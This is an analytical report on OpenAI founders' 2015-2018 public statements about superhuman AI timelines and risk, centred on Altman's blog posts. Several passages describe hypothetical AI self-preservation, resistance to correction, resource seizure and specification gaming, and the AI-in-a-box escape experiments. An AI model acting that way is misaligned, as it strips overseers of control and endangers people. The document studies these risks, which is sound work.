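# What OpenAI's founders said about the arrival and danger of superhuman AI, 2015 to 2018

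## OpenAI, its founders and the words they used

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence (AI) organisation that began as a nonprofit research company in December 2015. Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had already warned in public that machines more intelligent than people could end humanity. Over the next three years, the founders used blog posts, interviews, talks and company documents to repeatedly discuss that danger and when such machines might arrive. Their statements vary widely in how much they commit the speaker to. This report uses only public statements as evidence, and the founders may have believed other things in private.

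OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015 and said it aimed to advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a return for investors. It would encourage its researchers to publish their work and share any patents with the world. Its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. The funders included Altman, Musk, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and the companies Amazon Web Services and Infosys.

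Altman and Musk were the co-chairs. Musk ran the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Altman came from Y Combinator, which Fortune (2015) described as a startup accelerator. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had held the same post at the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, was a machine learning researcher who had worked at Google. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist from Stanford, was another founding member. Only Sutskever and Karpathy, of these five, had research careers in the field.

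### What AI could do in 2015

Most of the excitement at the time came from deep learning. This method uses a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. The network adjusts the strength of its connections as it works through examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand.

In image recognition the usual test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A program gets five guesses for each picture and errs if none of them is the right label. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reduced the error to 4.94 per cent, against 5.1 per cent for a human. Karpathy built the web page that tested people on the task, and noted that the best of them reached 5.1 per cent only after a lot of training. The machine's lead of 0.16 percentage points is weak evidence that it was better than people at recognising images, because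 the human figure rests on 1,500 images and has a standard error of √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 points. People also lost marks mainly on fine distinctions, such as those among 120 breeds of dog, and on categories they did not know were on the list. He, Zhang and colleagues warned that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general, and their system still failed on 49 per cent of the pictures of letter openers.

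Speech recognition shows the same unevenness. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Speech 2*, trained a system at the Chinese company Baidu on 11,940 hours of English and paid people to transcribe the same test recordings. On clear speech read aloud from newspapers and audiobooks, the system beat the transcribers on three of four test sets, with an error rate of 3.60 per cent against their 5.03 on one set of newspaper readings. On readings recorded in places such as buses, cafés and streets, the system's error rate was 21.79 per cent and the transcribers' was 11.84. The system also did clearly worse than the transcribers on American, Commonwealth and European accents.

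The result closest to the founders' later concerns came from video games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (February 2015), described a Google DeepMind program that learned Atari games by trial and error, given only the pixels, the score and the available actions. The researchers used the same design and settings for 49 games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional games tester scores 100, the program passed 75, the researchers' threshold for "human-level", on 29 of them. It did badly at games that need long planning, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a plain-language account, *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that such methods would one day let a user ask Google to plan a backpacking trip through Europe.

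Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that people were still better than machines at learning new concepts, understanding scenes, and acquiring and understanding language. They thought creativity, common sense and general reasoning were hard even to understand in computational terms. A reporter who covered OpenAI's launch in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* thought that even a toddler's intelligence would probably take much more than deep learning. Anyone who predicted in 2015 when human-level AI would arrive was therefore forecasting a system that nobody yet knew how to build.

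### Four names for what was coming

In his early 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman used the term superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) for machine intelligence that surpasses human intelligence. He did not list the tasks involved or say whether the machine must surpass an average adult, the best expert in each field or all of humanity working together, though the difference is important.

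Brockman and Sutskever, who signed OpenAI's launch announcement, wrote of "human-level AI", meaning AI with human performance on virtually every intellectual task. They did not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). By the time OpenAI had 60 full-time researchers, its website described its mission as building safe AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

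Superintelligence is a level above AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, used the word for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Popular writers also distinguished the two levels. In 2015, Tim Urban used AGI on his blog Wait But Why for a machine at least as capable as a human across the board, and "artificial superintelligence" for one far smarter than any human.

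These events could happen at different times. A machine might do most paid work better than people and still fail at some intellectual tasks, in which case AGI in the charter's sense would come before human-level AI in the announcement's sense. The reverse is also possible, because much valuable work is physical, and a program with every intellectual skill but no capable robot body could not do a plumber's job. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, complained that forecasters rarely said precisely which level of ability they were forecasting, so two of them might have "radically different things" in mind. He also pointed out that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on a list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others.

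Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence. Altman thought this step might be short, because a machine able to improve its own software could speed up its own progress (recursive self-improvement). Computer chess is a precedent for a slow transition. Chess programs took decades to go from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

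### Bostrom's book

Altman recommended *Superintelligence* to his readers as the best thing he had seen on the topic, and Musk endorsed it too. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously* and set out its argument, which goes roughly as follows. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not care about people. Some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, will be useful to it whatever its final goal. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to turn the whole Earth into paperclips. If such a machine also pulled far ahead of every rival before anyone could correct it, the default outcome would be catastrophe.

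The last step depends on takeoff speed, for which Bostrom offered a simple formula:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. At some point the system does most of the work on itself, so the effort grows with its intelligence. If the effort is proportional to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, growth is exponential. If the difficulty also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and growth is linear.

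The critics Brundage quoted disputed different parts of this account. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who became an adviser to OpenAI at its launch, suspected that the difficulty might rise so steeply that machines would reach a limit, perhaps one that human intelligence already faces. The researcher Katja Grace doubted the numerator because she found surprisingly little evidence that spending more money on a technology makes it progress much faster. The economist Robin Hanson thought intelligence was a name for many separate skills, with no single way to improve them all, so he could not see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. The three objections bear on whether the change would be sudden and whether one machine would end up in control, but none shows that superhuman machines will not come.

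Bostrom was cautious about dates. He thought human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century, and some chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. Even if it arrived late, there was reason to worry already, because making such a machine safe might take decades of research.

### The expert survey

Bostrom drew his sense of expert opinion partly from a poll that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had run in 2012 and 2013. A short version came out in 2014, and the full account is Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), by which they meant a machine able to do most human jobs as well as an ordinary person or better. Respondents assumed that science would go on without major disruption, and named the years by which they saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 per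 cent probability that HLMI would exist. The median answers were these:

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
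| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The year 2040 is the baseline for the period, with some reservations. People who attended conferences on AGI, and so were likely to think it achievable, supplied 72 of the 170 replies; every other group put the even chance eight to ten years later. Muehlhauser trusted only the most-cited group, which had 29 people. Some sceptics refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. They found no sign in these that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle much. They presented the results as a gauge of opinion, not as well-founded predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey with 2,778 respondents,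 about sixteen times as many, but no survey of that size existed when OpenAI's founders began to speak on the subject.

Müller and Bostrom also asked about superintelligence, meaning a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The median respondent gave it a 10 per cent chance of following HLMI within two years and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. Someone who gives HLMI an even chance by 2040, and superintelligence a 75 per cent chance within thirty years of HLMI, whenever HLMI arrives, must give superintelligence at least a 37.5 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.75) by 2070. Quoting that person as expecting superintelligence by 2040 would be a mistake. Respondents gave an average probability of 18 per cent to an existential catastrophe and another 13 per cent to an outcome that was bad on balance. The most-cited authors put catastrophe at 8 per cent.

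### Five questions for a dated claim

A founder's remark about timing can sound definite without being so. Five questions help to tell:

1. Which event does the speaker mean?
2. What date, or range of dates, does the speaker give?
3. With what probability? "Could" and "might" fit 2 per cent as well as 90.
4. Is it the speaker's own view, or a report of what other people think?
5. What would show it wrong?

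No event in any year would disprove this invented claim: "Many experts think truly intelligent machines could be here sooner than anyone expects." "Truly intelligent machines" might refer to any of the events above, or to something lesser. The claim gives no date, only a comparison with expectations that nobody has stated, and "could" leaves the probability open. The speaker can also disown the view because it is attributed to unnamed experts.

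The following invented claim is at the other extreme and uses a definition adapted from one that Muehlhauser proposed: "I think there is an 80 per cent chance that by the end of 2035 a machine will be able to do 95 per cent of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median worker, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost." It includes an event, a date, a probability and an owner. The fifth question is a little harder to answer, because the speaker leaves a 20 per cent chance of no such machine. If 2036 begins without one, the claim is not strictly refuted, but it is weaker, because a rival who had put the chance of the machine at 20 per cent gave four times as much probability to what happened.

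The questions measure how specific a claim is, not how likely it is to be true or how confident the speaker sounds. In 2015 Muehlhauser himself forecast, with 70 per cent confidence, that HLMI was 10 to 120 years away, and he called even that estimate unstable. The range is enormous, but the forecast is more specific than many confident remarks about machines that are nearly here, because it includes an event, a range of years, a probability and a named forecaster.

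## Altman's two blog posts on machine intelligence, early 2015

Altman published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his personal blog on 25 February 2015, more than nine months before OpenAI's launch. He was then president of Y Combinator, a job he held from 2014 to 2019 according to OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026). The post explains why people should fear machine intelligence, and Altman promised a second one for the next day on what to do about it. Part 2 came out the following week, in the first six days of March. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), dated Friday 6 March, says part 2 appeared "this week", and the technology site VentureBeat, which covered part 2 on the day it appeared, says part 1 came out "last week".

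Altman had planned to write only the second post, but added the first after a few people read his drafts. He thanked seven readers, three of whom knew the subject well. Dario Amodei, whose help he singled out, worked on the Baidu speech recogniser and now runs the AI company Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the Open Philanthropy study of AI timelines later that year.

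### The argument for danger

Altman began his argument in part 1 with a sentence people still quote, that the development of SMI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This ranks SMI against other threats but doesn't give a probability of extinction. Altman thought other disasters were more certain to happen, such as an engineered virus that incubates for a long time and then kills most of those infected, but he doubted that they would kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from SMI at 1 per cent, and from each other cause at a tenth of that, can agree with the sentence, and so can someone who puts the chance from SMI at 60 per cent. Altman came closer to giving odds in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, where he wrote that SMI might solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that in his opinion this was "not the default case".

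Altman began from the claim that SMI will very likely exist at some point. He suggested that human intelligence might be a small number of algorithms running on a lot of computing power, and that human brains look much like chimpanzee brains yet produce very different abilities. The chimpanzee comparison suggests that a modest change to a brain that already sees, moves and learns can make a huge difference, but a programmer in 2015 had no equivalent of a chimpanzee to start from, which weakens the comparison. Altman could answer that he had set no deadline. His claim requires only that people keep trying and that a computer can, in principle, do whatever neurons do.

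Altman next argued that such a machine could kill everyone without being evil. He thought it more probable that the machine "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people are using. He compared this to hand-washing, which we do without any ill will toward bacteria. But bacteria still flourish after centuries of hand-washing, because nobody has a reason to kill the ones in the soil. An indifferent machine would cause extinction only if it took so much land, energy or air that too little was left for people. Bostrom argued that a machine whose goal had no upper limit would do this, and that one with a modest goal could too, because it can always use more resources to make more certain that it has succeeded. His argument about modest goals holds for a machine that maximizes its probability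 of success but not for one that stops when the job is good enough, and nobody in 2015 knew which kind SMI would be.

Altman gave special attention to self-preservation. Programs usually have a "fitness function", a quantity they are designed to maximize, and he expected someone to eventually choose "survive and reproduce". Even if nobody did, survival would be a useful subgoal of many other goals. Bostrom lists it among his intermediate goals, and the researcher Steve Omohundro made the same point in 2008, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

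A program adopts a subgoal only if it can work out that the subgoal is useful. DeepMind's Atari program learned to keep its character alive when dying lost it points, but it had no information about the computer it ran on and would have done nothing to stop someone unplugging it. This objection gets weaker as machines get more capable, since anything that deserved the name SMI would understand that people can switch it off. A harder problem for Altman's argument is that self-preservation gives a machine a reason to keep people alive for as long as it needs them to run the power stations and make its chips, as every machine did in 2015. He partly granted this when he wrote that SMI was especially far from being able to "build killer robots with no help at all from humans".

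Altman also worried that a machine might meet the goal it was given without doing what people wanted. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often achieve their fitness function in ways that nobody predicted. He gave no example, but one would be a cleaning robot that scores a point for each gram of dust it picks up and raises its score by emptying its bag on the floor and starting again. Programmers routinely notice such mistakes, change the scoring and run the program again. Altman's worry makes sense only if they can no longer do this, either because the machine resists correction or because it becomes dangerous before anyone has noticed the mistake. This step in his argument therefore depends on the previous one and on takeoff speed, and a reader who expects slow progress with many small accidents along the way has good reason to be less afraid than he was.

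Altman's two remaining considerations are less rigorous. He wrote that evolution will continue and that if humans are no longer the fittest species, "we may go away". But fitness in biology means leaving descendants, and many species less intelligent than humans do that well. Species disappear when others take the resources they live on, so this repeats the earlier argument about resources.

He also said that surviving SMI might be impossible. He offered one of his four favourite explanations of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems to have room for many civilisations yet shows no sign of any. In this explanation, biological intelligence may always create machine intelligence, which wipes it out and then "for some reason" makes itself undetectable. The explanation needs that last step because we should otherwise see the machines that replaced each civilisation. But the step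 fits badly with his main argument. A machine that kills its makers for their resources would presumably go on to use the resources of other planets and stars, which would be hard to hide.

### Ten years, or one hundred

Altman returned to the question of timing again and again in both posts. These are the main phrases, with dates counted from 2015:

| Phrase | Post | Event | Date implied | How firmly he held it |
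|---|---|---|---|---|
| "many, many years away" | Part 1 | SMI | None | He was reporting how it felt to most people in the field |
| "at some point" | Part 1 | SMI | None | Very likely |
| "somewhat far away" | Part 1 | SMI | None | Probably |
| "ten or one hundred years away" | Part 1 | Machine intelligence | 2025 or 2115 | He found it difficult to have strong opinions |
| 40 years from now | Part 1 | "Somewhere crazy" | 2055 | He found it hard to think otherwise |
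| "one algorithm away" | Part 1 | Emulating human intelligence | Any time | It could be so, or "we could be completely off track" |
| "probably still decades away" | Part 2 | SMI | 2035 or later | Probably |
| "in the next century" | Part 2 | "The most randomness ever injected into the system" | By 2115 | A flat prediction |

Only the last two rows do much to narrow the date. "Decades" means at least two, so Altman gave SMI a better than even chance of arriving after early 2035. If the great injection of randomness is SMI, which the context suggests, and if "we are going to have" it means a probability of at least 90 per cent, then he also gave SMI at most a 10 per cent chance of arriving after 2115 or never. Together these imply a chance of more than 40 per cent that SMI arrives between 2035 and 2115. Someone who expected SMI in 2040 could have written both sentences, and so could someone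 who expected it in 2090. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's poll expected a somewhat lower level of ability by 2040.

Altman ended part 1 by calling it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that SMI would be very dangerous but was "never going to happen or definitely very far off". This is consistent with his own view that SMI was probably far off, because he was objecting to the word "definitely". He did not think anyone knew enough to plan on SMI being far off. If the safety research takes decades, as Bostrom thought it might, even a small chance of SMI in ten years is a reason to start now. VentureBeat reported that Altman set no date for his proposed regulations but clearly felt a sense of urgency.

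To support the claim about 40 years, Altman looked back over the previous 40, which began with the video game Pong and ended with computers that could beat people at most games and virtual reality so good that it was "difficult to be sure if it's virtual or real". The description of virtual reality was exaggerated in 2015, and the best Go players could still beat any program. Altman himself pointed out the larger weakness, that the same 40 years had brought little progress on learning and creativity, the parts that seemed really hard. Basic search with a lot of computing power had simply worked better than anyone expected.

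Altman also explained why people might underestimate progress. Whenever a program gets good at a task such as chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, he wrote, people decide that the task never needed real intelligence. And if intelligence emerges from a few algorithms plus computing power, a field could be close to success with nothing impressive to show for it. That is possible, but a field that is completely off track would look the same, as he acknowledged in his "one algorithm away" sentence.

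Altman's next post, *Technology predictions*, listed predictions that had turned out wrong. Most were too pessimistic, though one, from late 2013, confidently forecast that bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine in 1933, and Wilbur Wright confessed that in 1901, two years before he flew, he had expected human flight to take another fifty years. Altman ended the list with a line of his own, which he attributed to "many otherwise smart people" in 2015: "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous." He admitted that some of the quotations were probably apocryphal. He had also picked them because they failed, so they don't show how often sceptics are wrong.

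### The double exponential

In part 1, Altman came closest to a quantitative argument when he claimed that progress in machine intelligence is "a double exponential function". He reasoned that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially, and that self-improving software "will improve itself at an exponential rate". Progress might therefore look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical".

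An exponential quantity has a constant doubling time. With a growth rate r and a starting value I₀, it follows

I(t) = I₀ · e^(rt)

If two things that both grow this way multiply each other, as better programs and faster computers might, the result is

e^(at) × e^(bt) = e^((a + b)t)

This is one ordinary exponential with a shorter doubling time. Two exponential trends side by side do not make a double exponential. For that, the growth rate itself has to grow exponentially. If the rate starts at r₀ and rises as r₀ · e^(kt), then

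I(t) = I₀ · exp[(r₀ / k) · (e^(kt) − 1)]

and the doubling time keeps shrinking.

One way to get this from Altman's ingredients is to suppose that a program needs a fixed number of operations to double its own quality, that today's computers take a year to perform them, and that people make computers twice as fast at the end of every year. The program then doubles its quality once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1 doublings in n years. After one year, quality times speed is 4 times its starting value, the same as if software and hardware each doubled once a year independently. After five years, the independent trends give a factor of 1,024, while the self-improving program on faster machines gives about 69 billion. After ten years, the factors are about a million and roughly 10^311.

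So the claim is coherent if faster computers speed up the self-improvement, but Altman did not say that they would, or give any figures. His "will" also matters, because self-improving software of this kind did not exist in 2015, so that half of the function was a prediction. Bengio's objection to Bostrom applies here too. If the number of operations needed for each doubling of quality rises fast enough, growth is no longer double exponential.

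It is also unclear what the function measures. Eighteen days earlier, Grace (2015) had pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that an AI's skills may develop at different rates. If they do, there is no single quantity called machine intelligence to plot. Computing power has a unit, but useful ability may rise much more slowly. If ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in computing power produces linear growth in ability, and double-exponential growth produces exponential growth.

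A double exponential never goes vertical either. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if it is faster still, for instance if the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of intelligence. In Bostrom's formula, that happens when effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it. Altman probably meant only that the curve would look vertical to the people living through it. He added in brackets that the change might instead be so gradual that we would barely notice it, so his claim of double exponential growth rules out very little. It also gives no date, because nobody knew the starting value, the growth rates or the value that counts as superhuman.

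### The brain estimate

In a footnote to part 2, Altman told readers to make their own guess by thinking about computing power and algorithms. For computing power, he told them to assume that a human brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), and that the average neuron fires 5 times a second. They could then ask when a machine would have enough memory and speed to simulate that, a calculation he did not do himself.

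Each time a neuron fires, a signal reaches all its synapses, so the number of events is

100 trillion synapses × 5 firings a second = 5 × 10^14 synaptic events a second

Altman did not say how many arithmetic operations a computer needs to simulate one event. One might be enough if a synapse just adds a number to a total, but it might take 100 or 1,000 if the timing and chemistry of the synapse matter. The TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by their measured speed at solving linear equations, shows when the world's fastest machine passed the speed each estimate requires. Speeds are in petaflop/s, or million billion operations a second.

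| Operations per event | Speed needed | First machine above it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Roadrunner (1.03) | June 2008 |
| 100 | 50 | Sunway TaihuLight (93) | June 2016 |
| 1,000 | 500 | Frontier (1,102) | June 2022 |

The dates span fourteen years and differ only in the assumed number of operations per event, which Altman left out. Using theoretical peak speeds, which are higher than measured ones, would move them to 2007, 2013 and 2020. From Roadrunner to Frontier the top speed doubled about every 1.4 years, so each extra factor of ten in the operations per event delays the date by four to five years. At that pace, a faithful simulation that needed a million operations per event would have to wait until about 2034. An average firing rate of once a second instead of five times would make every date about three years earlier.

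Memory was less of an obstacle. At four bytes per synapse, the brain's connections take up 400 terabytes, and Tianhe-2, the fastest supercomputer when Altman wrote, had more than twice that. It ran at 33.9 petaflop/s, or 68 operations for every synaptic event. By Altman's own method, the hardware already existed if simulating each event takes 68 operations or fewer, and was seven years away if it takes 1,000. Neither estimate amounts to "decades". The footnote supports the sentence it is attached to only if the simulation needs far more computation, if it would take years for a brain-sized computer to become cheap enough for ordinary research, or if the algorithms would take longer than the hardware.

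The real problem is the algorithms, which the multiplication leaves out. A simulated brain with its synapses set at random would do nothing useful. Someone would have to copy the settings from a living brain, which nobody could do, or find a way for the machine to learn them. Learning also takes computing power. Twenty years of experience at 5 × 10^14 events a second comes to about 3 × 10^23 events, not counting those used to try methods that fail.

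In the rest of the footnote, Altman gave only his impressions of algorithms. Neural networks had done better than he expected at taking in information, such as writing captions for complicated photographs. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, had also done better than he expected at choosing actions, and he mentioned software that beat people at video games it had never seen before. This sounds like DeepMind's Atari program, though that program had to practise each game at length to play well. Unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, had been weaker, and he thought it was probably a critical part of human intelligence. He ended by saying that he had no reason to believe any of this was beyond a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If he was right, SMI is possible, but anyone predicting its date still has to guess how long the missing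 ideas will take to find.

### What he wanted governments to do

Altman thought that technology was often over-regulated, but he supported regulation where "the survival of humanity is in question". He wanted the US and all other governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). He thought the United States would need a new agency to do this, because the government had lost the technology industry's trust over the previous two years. He expected the first serious dangers to come from people and SMI working together, so he wanted regulation to cover deliberate misuse, such as an attack on financial markets or air traffic control, as well as accidents. He cited SILEX, a privately developed laser method of enriching uranium that the US government classified, as a precedent for secrecy.

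Altman made five proposals and expected critics to find them "not nearly specific enough", which he said was definitely true. The first was to observe progress. Regulators would look worldwide for groups training a significant machine intelligence or already getting help from one. Companies working on superhuman machine intelligence would show regulators from time to time what their systems could do, without revealing how. This is the most practical of the five proposals, since an inspector can test a system without knowing how to make it safe. It works less well when a group hides from inspectors or a system gets much better between visits.

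His second proposal was a set of safeguards against accidents. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", which he did not define, development might have to happen on computers with no network connection. A person would have to approve each round of self-improvement before the software could start the next, and outsiders would review parts of the code. Altman was not very optimistic that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors, because "humans will always be the weak link".

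As evidence, Altman pointed to the AI-in-a-box experiments, in which one person plays an AI locked in a computer and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, played the AI twice in 2002 and once in 2005, and according to *Timeline of AI safety* the gatekeeper released him all three times. Three games with volunteers, whose transcripts Yudkowsky kept private, are weak evidence, but they do show that some people give in to a merely human persuader even when they could win by continuing to say no.

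Altman's third proposal was that the first SMI should cause no direct or indirect harm to humanity, should detect any other SMI in development but do nothing beyond detecting it, and should otherwise have no effect on the world. He equated the rule against harm with Isaac Asimov's "zeroth law" of robotics, under which a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The inaction clause conflicts with Altman's detection rule, because the clause would require a machine that detected a hostile SMI to step in. Without the clause the rules are consistent, but the machine would be almost useless, because even warning people about a rival SMI would be an action beyond detection. Altman had been more hopeful in a February 2015 post about the "software revolution", where he suggested that a good AI might stop a bad one. In part 2 he said that nobody knew how to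 implement any of these rules, and that the research needed to start now.

In his last two proposals, Altman said governments should give a lot of money to groups that comply, especially those working on safety, and develop a long-term framework for living alongside SMI. He thought the framework could wait, and that its most optimistic version was some kind of human-machine merge, an idea he took up again in 2017.

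Altman expected regulation to work partly because most venture investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. He thought a lone inventor might develop superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) first, but that a well-funded group of very smart people was more likely to, probably one with some connection to US companies. To those who feared that regulation would let another country develop SMI first, he replied that "a little bit of regulation" would not erase the huge US lead. That is reasonable for inspections and code reviews, but harder to reconcile with what he wrote about self-improvement. Suppose a program can double its ability in a day, and a human check takes a week after each doubling. In eight days, the regulated program doubles once and an unregulated rival doubles eight times, so a lead that took years to build could disappear in a few weeks. Altman's proposals therefore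 depend on other governments passing similar laws, which he recommended, or on self-improvement being much slower than he feared.

### What Altman has said since

Altman stood by the most famous sentence in March 2023, when the journalist Kara Swisher read it to him on her podcast shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. New York Magazine also published the interview in print as *On With Kara Swisher* (2023). He answered "I still think so", and when Swisher added that he had also called AI the greatest technology ever, he said he still believed both. He thought more people would now agree with him than in 2015, when his position had seemed crazy.

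Altman now described the danger as growing in stages, though. In the New York Magazine interview he started with harms that GPT-4 might already contribute to, such as computer break-ins and disinformation, then moved to what a bad actor might do with much more powerful systems, and finally to runaway AGI, which he called traditional science fiction. In 2015 he had suggested that work beyond a certain checkpoint be done on isolated computers. In 2023 he argued for releasing systems continually, so that people and regulators could get used to them and find the faults, and said "you can't do that in the lab". The two positions are compatible if GPT-4 was short of the checkpoint, but he had never said where the checkpoint was.

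He also told Swisher that when OpenAI started, he had not been sure it would work. That changed by 2018 or 2019, when he saw how predictably its models improved with more data and computing power. The Decoder reported that in a December 2025 post for OpenAI's tenth anniversary, he predicted the company would likely build superintelligence within ten years. In 2015 he had found it hard to choose between ten years and a hundred. His 2015 phrase "probably still decades away" could still turn out to be right, or very nearly so, because March 2035 will be two decades after the second post.

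Others have used the posts against him. In April 2026, after a man threw a petrol bomb at his house, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quoted the 2015 sentence and asked how the public was supposed to stay calm about the greatest threat to its existence. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also listed OpenAI's lobbying against a California safety bill and for a weaker European AI Act. That record conflicts somewhat with the second post, but less than the column suggests. Altman had asked in 2015 for rules with "minimal drag on innovation", and a person can want regulation of SMI and still oppose a particular bill.

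Altman's statements in late 2026 cover the same ground as the posts, without mentioning them. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September he named two ways in which AI could go very badly: people could lose control of it, or it could give one person, company or country enormous power. The second danger is largely absent from the 2015 posts, where the human threats are criminals and saboteurs. The same month, he told Fortune that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would pause or stop development if he had to, according to *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026). In October he put the chance of AI ending civilisation at "non-zero" and said that this risk was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI, according to *Altman深度访谈*, 赵's summary of a Vanity Fair interview. "Non-zero" commits him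 to even less than his 2015 wording, "probably the greatest threat".

On 30 November 2026, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, to be raised as confidence in safety grows. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Amodei announced the same day that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In the 2015 post that Amodei had read in draft, Altman had proposed that self-improving software should stop for human approval before each new round of improvement.

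## The launch announcement and first interviews, December 2015

Nine months after Altman's second post, OpenAI introduced itself in a short text that was much calmer about danger and gave no date for human-level AI. Brockman and Sutskever signed it for the OpenAI team, and it mentions Altman and Musk only as co-chairs and donors, so its differences from Altman's posts don't necessarily mean he had changed his mind. Both men had a chance to comment, though, because Brockman emailed Musk an early draft on 22 November and copied in Altman. The email, private at the time, is included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

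### The argument from a surprising history

Brockman and Sutskever called AI "a surprising field" and gave two examples. In the early days, people thought that solving a task such as chess would lead to the algorithms behind human-level intelligence. The solution turned out to be a search over a huge number of moves, which was much less general than they had hoped. Deep learning, by contrast, did better than people expected. Researchers had explored it for decades, and in the few years before 2015 it began to give the best results in recognising objects, translating text and recognising speech.

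OpenAI concluded from this history that it was "hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach". The examples support that conclusion. In one, people expected too much from a success, and in the other, an old method suddenly did better than its record suggested. Both are reasons to allow for a wide range of dates, early as well as late. But a person can find something hard to predict and still have a best guess, so anyone who gave the widely spread median answers in Müller and Bostrom's poll could have written the same sentence.

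Brockman and Sutskever were more definite that human-level AI would arrive at all. They wrote that the systems of 2015 had "impressive but narrow capabilities", and it seemed to them that people would keep whittling away at the constraints until, "in the extreme case", AI reached human performance on virtually every intellectual task. "In the extreme case" could describe the end of a process they expected to continue, or a scenario that might never happen. Their next paragraph supports the first reading, because they wrote "When it does" rather than "If it does". They gave no reason to think this progress would continue to human-level AI, and their own chess example counts against it, because chess programs stayed narrow even as they improved enough to beat everyone.

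### Benefit and damage

The announcement has one sentence on danger. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the possible benefits of human-level AI were hard to grasp, and that the harm it might do "if built or used incorrectly" was just as hard to picture. The sentence compares how hard the two outcomes are to imagine, not how likely they are, so someone could have agreed with it whether they put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

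They also said AI could do damage if it was built or used incorrectly, but put no such condition on the benefit. In March, Altman had written that a machine which solves humanity's problems was "not the default case", so in his view things could go badly without any unusual blunder. The two statements are compatible if building such a machine correctly is so difficult that most attempts would fail. The announcement gives little hint of Altman's view, though he was one of the co-chairs.

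Altman had written about the end of humanity, while Brockman and Sutskever wrote about damage to society in the announcement. They discussed human-level AI but did not mention machines that surpass people or improve themselves. Altman had asked for government regulation, while they wanted "a leading research institution" that would put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. Altman had also used chess as an example of people belittling progress, whereas the announcement used it as an example of people expecting too much.

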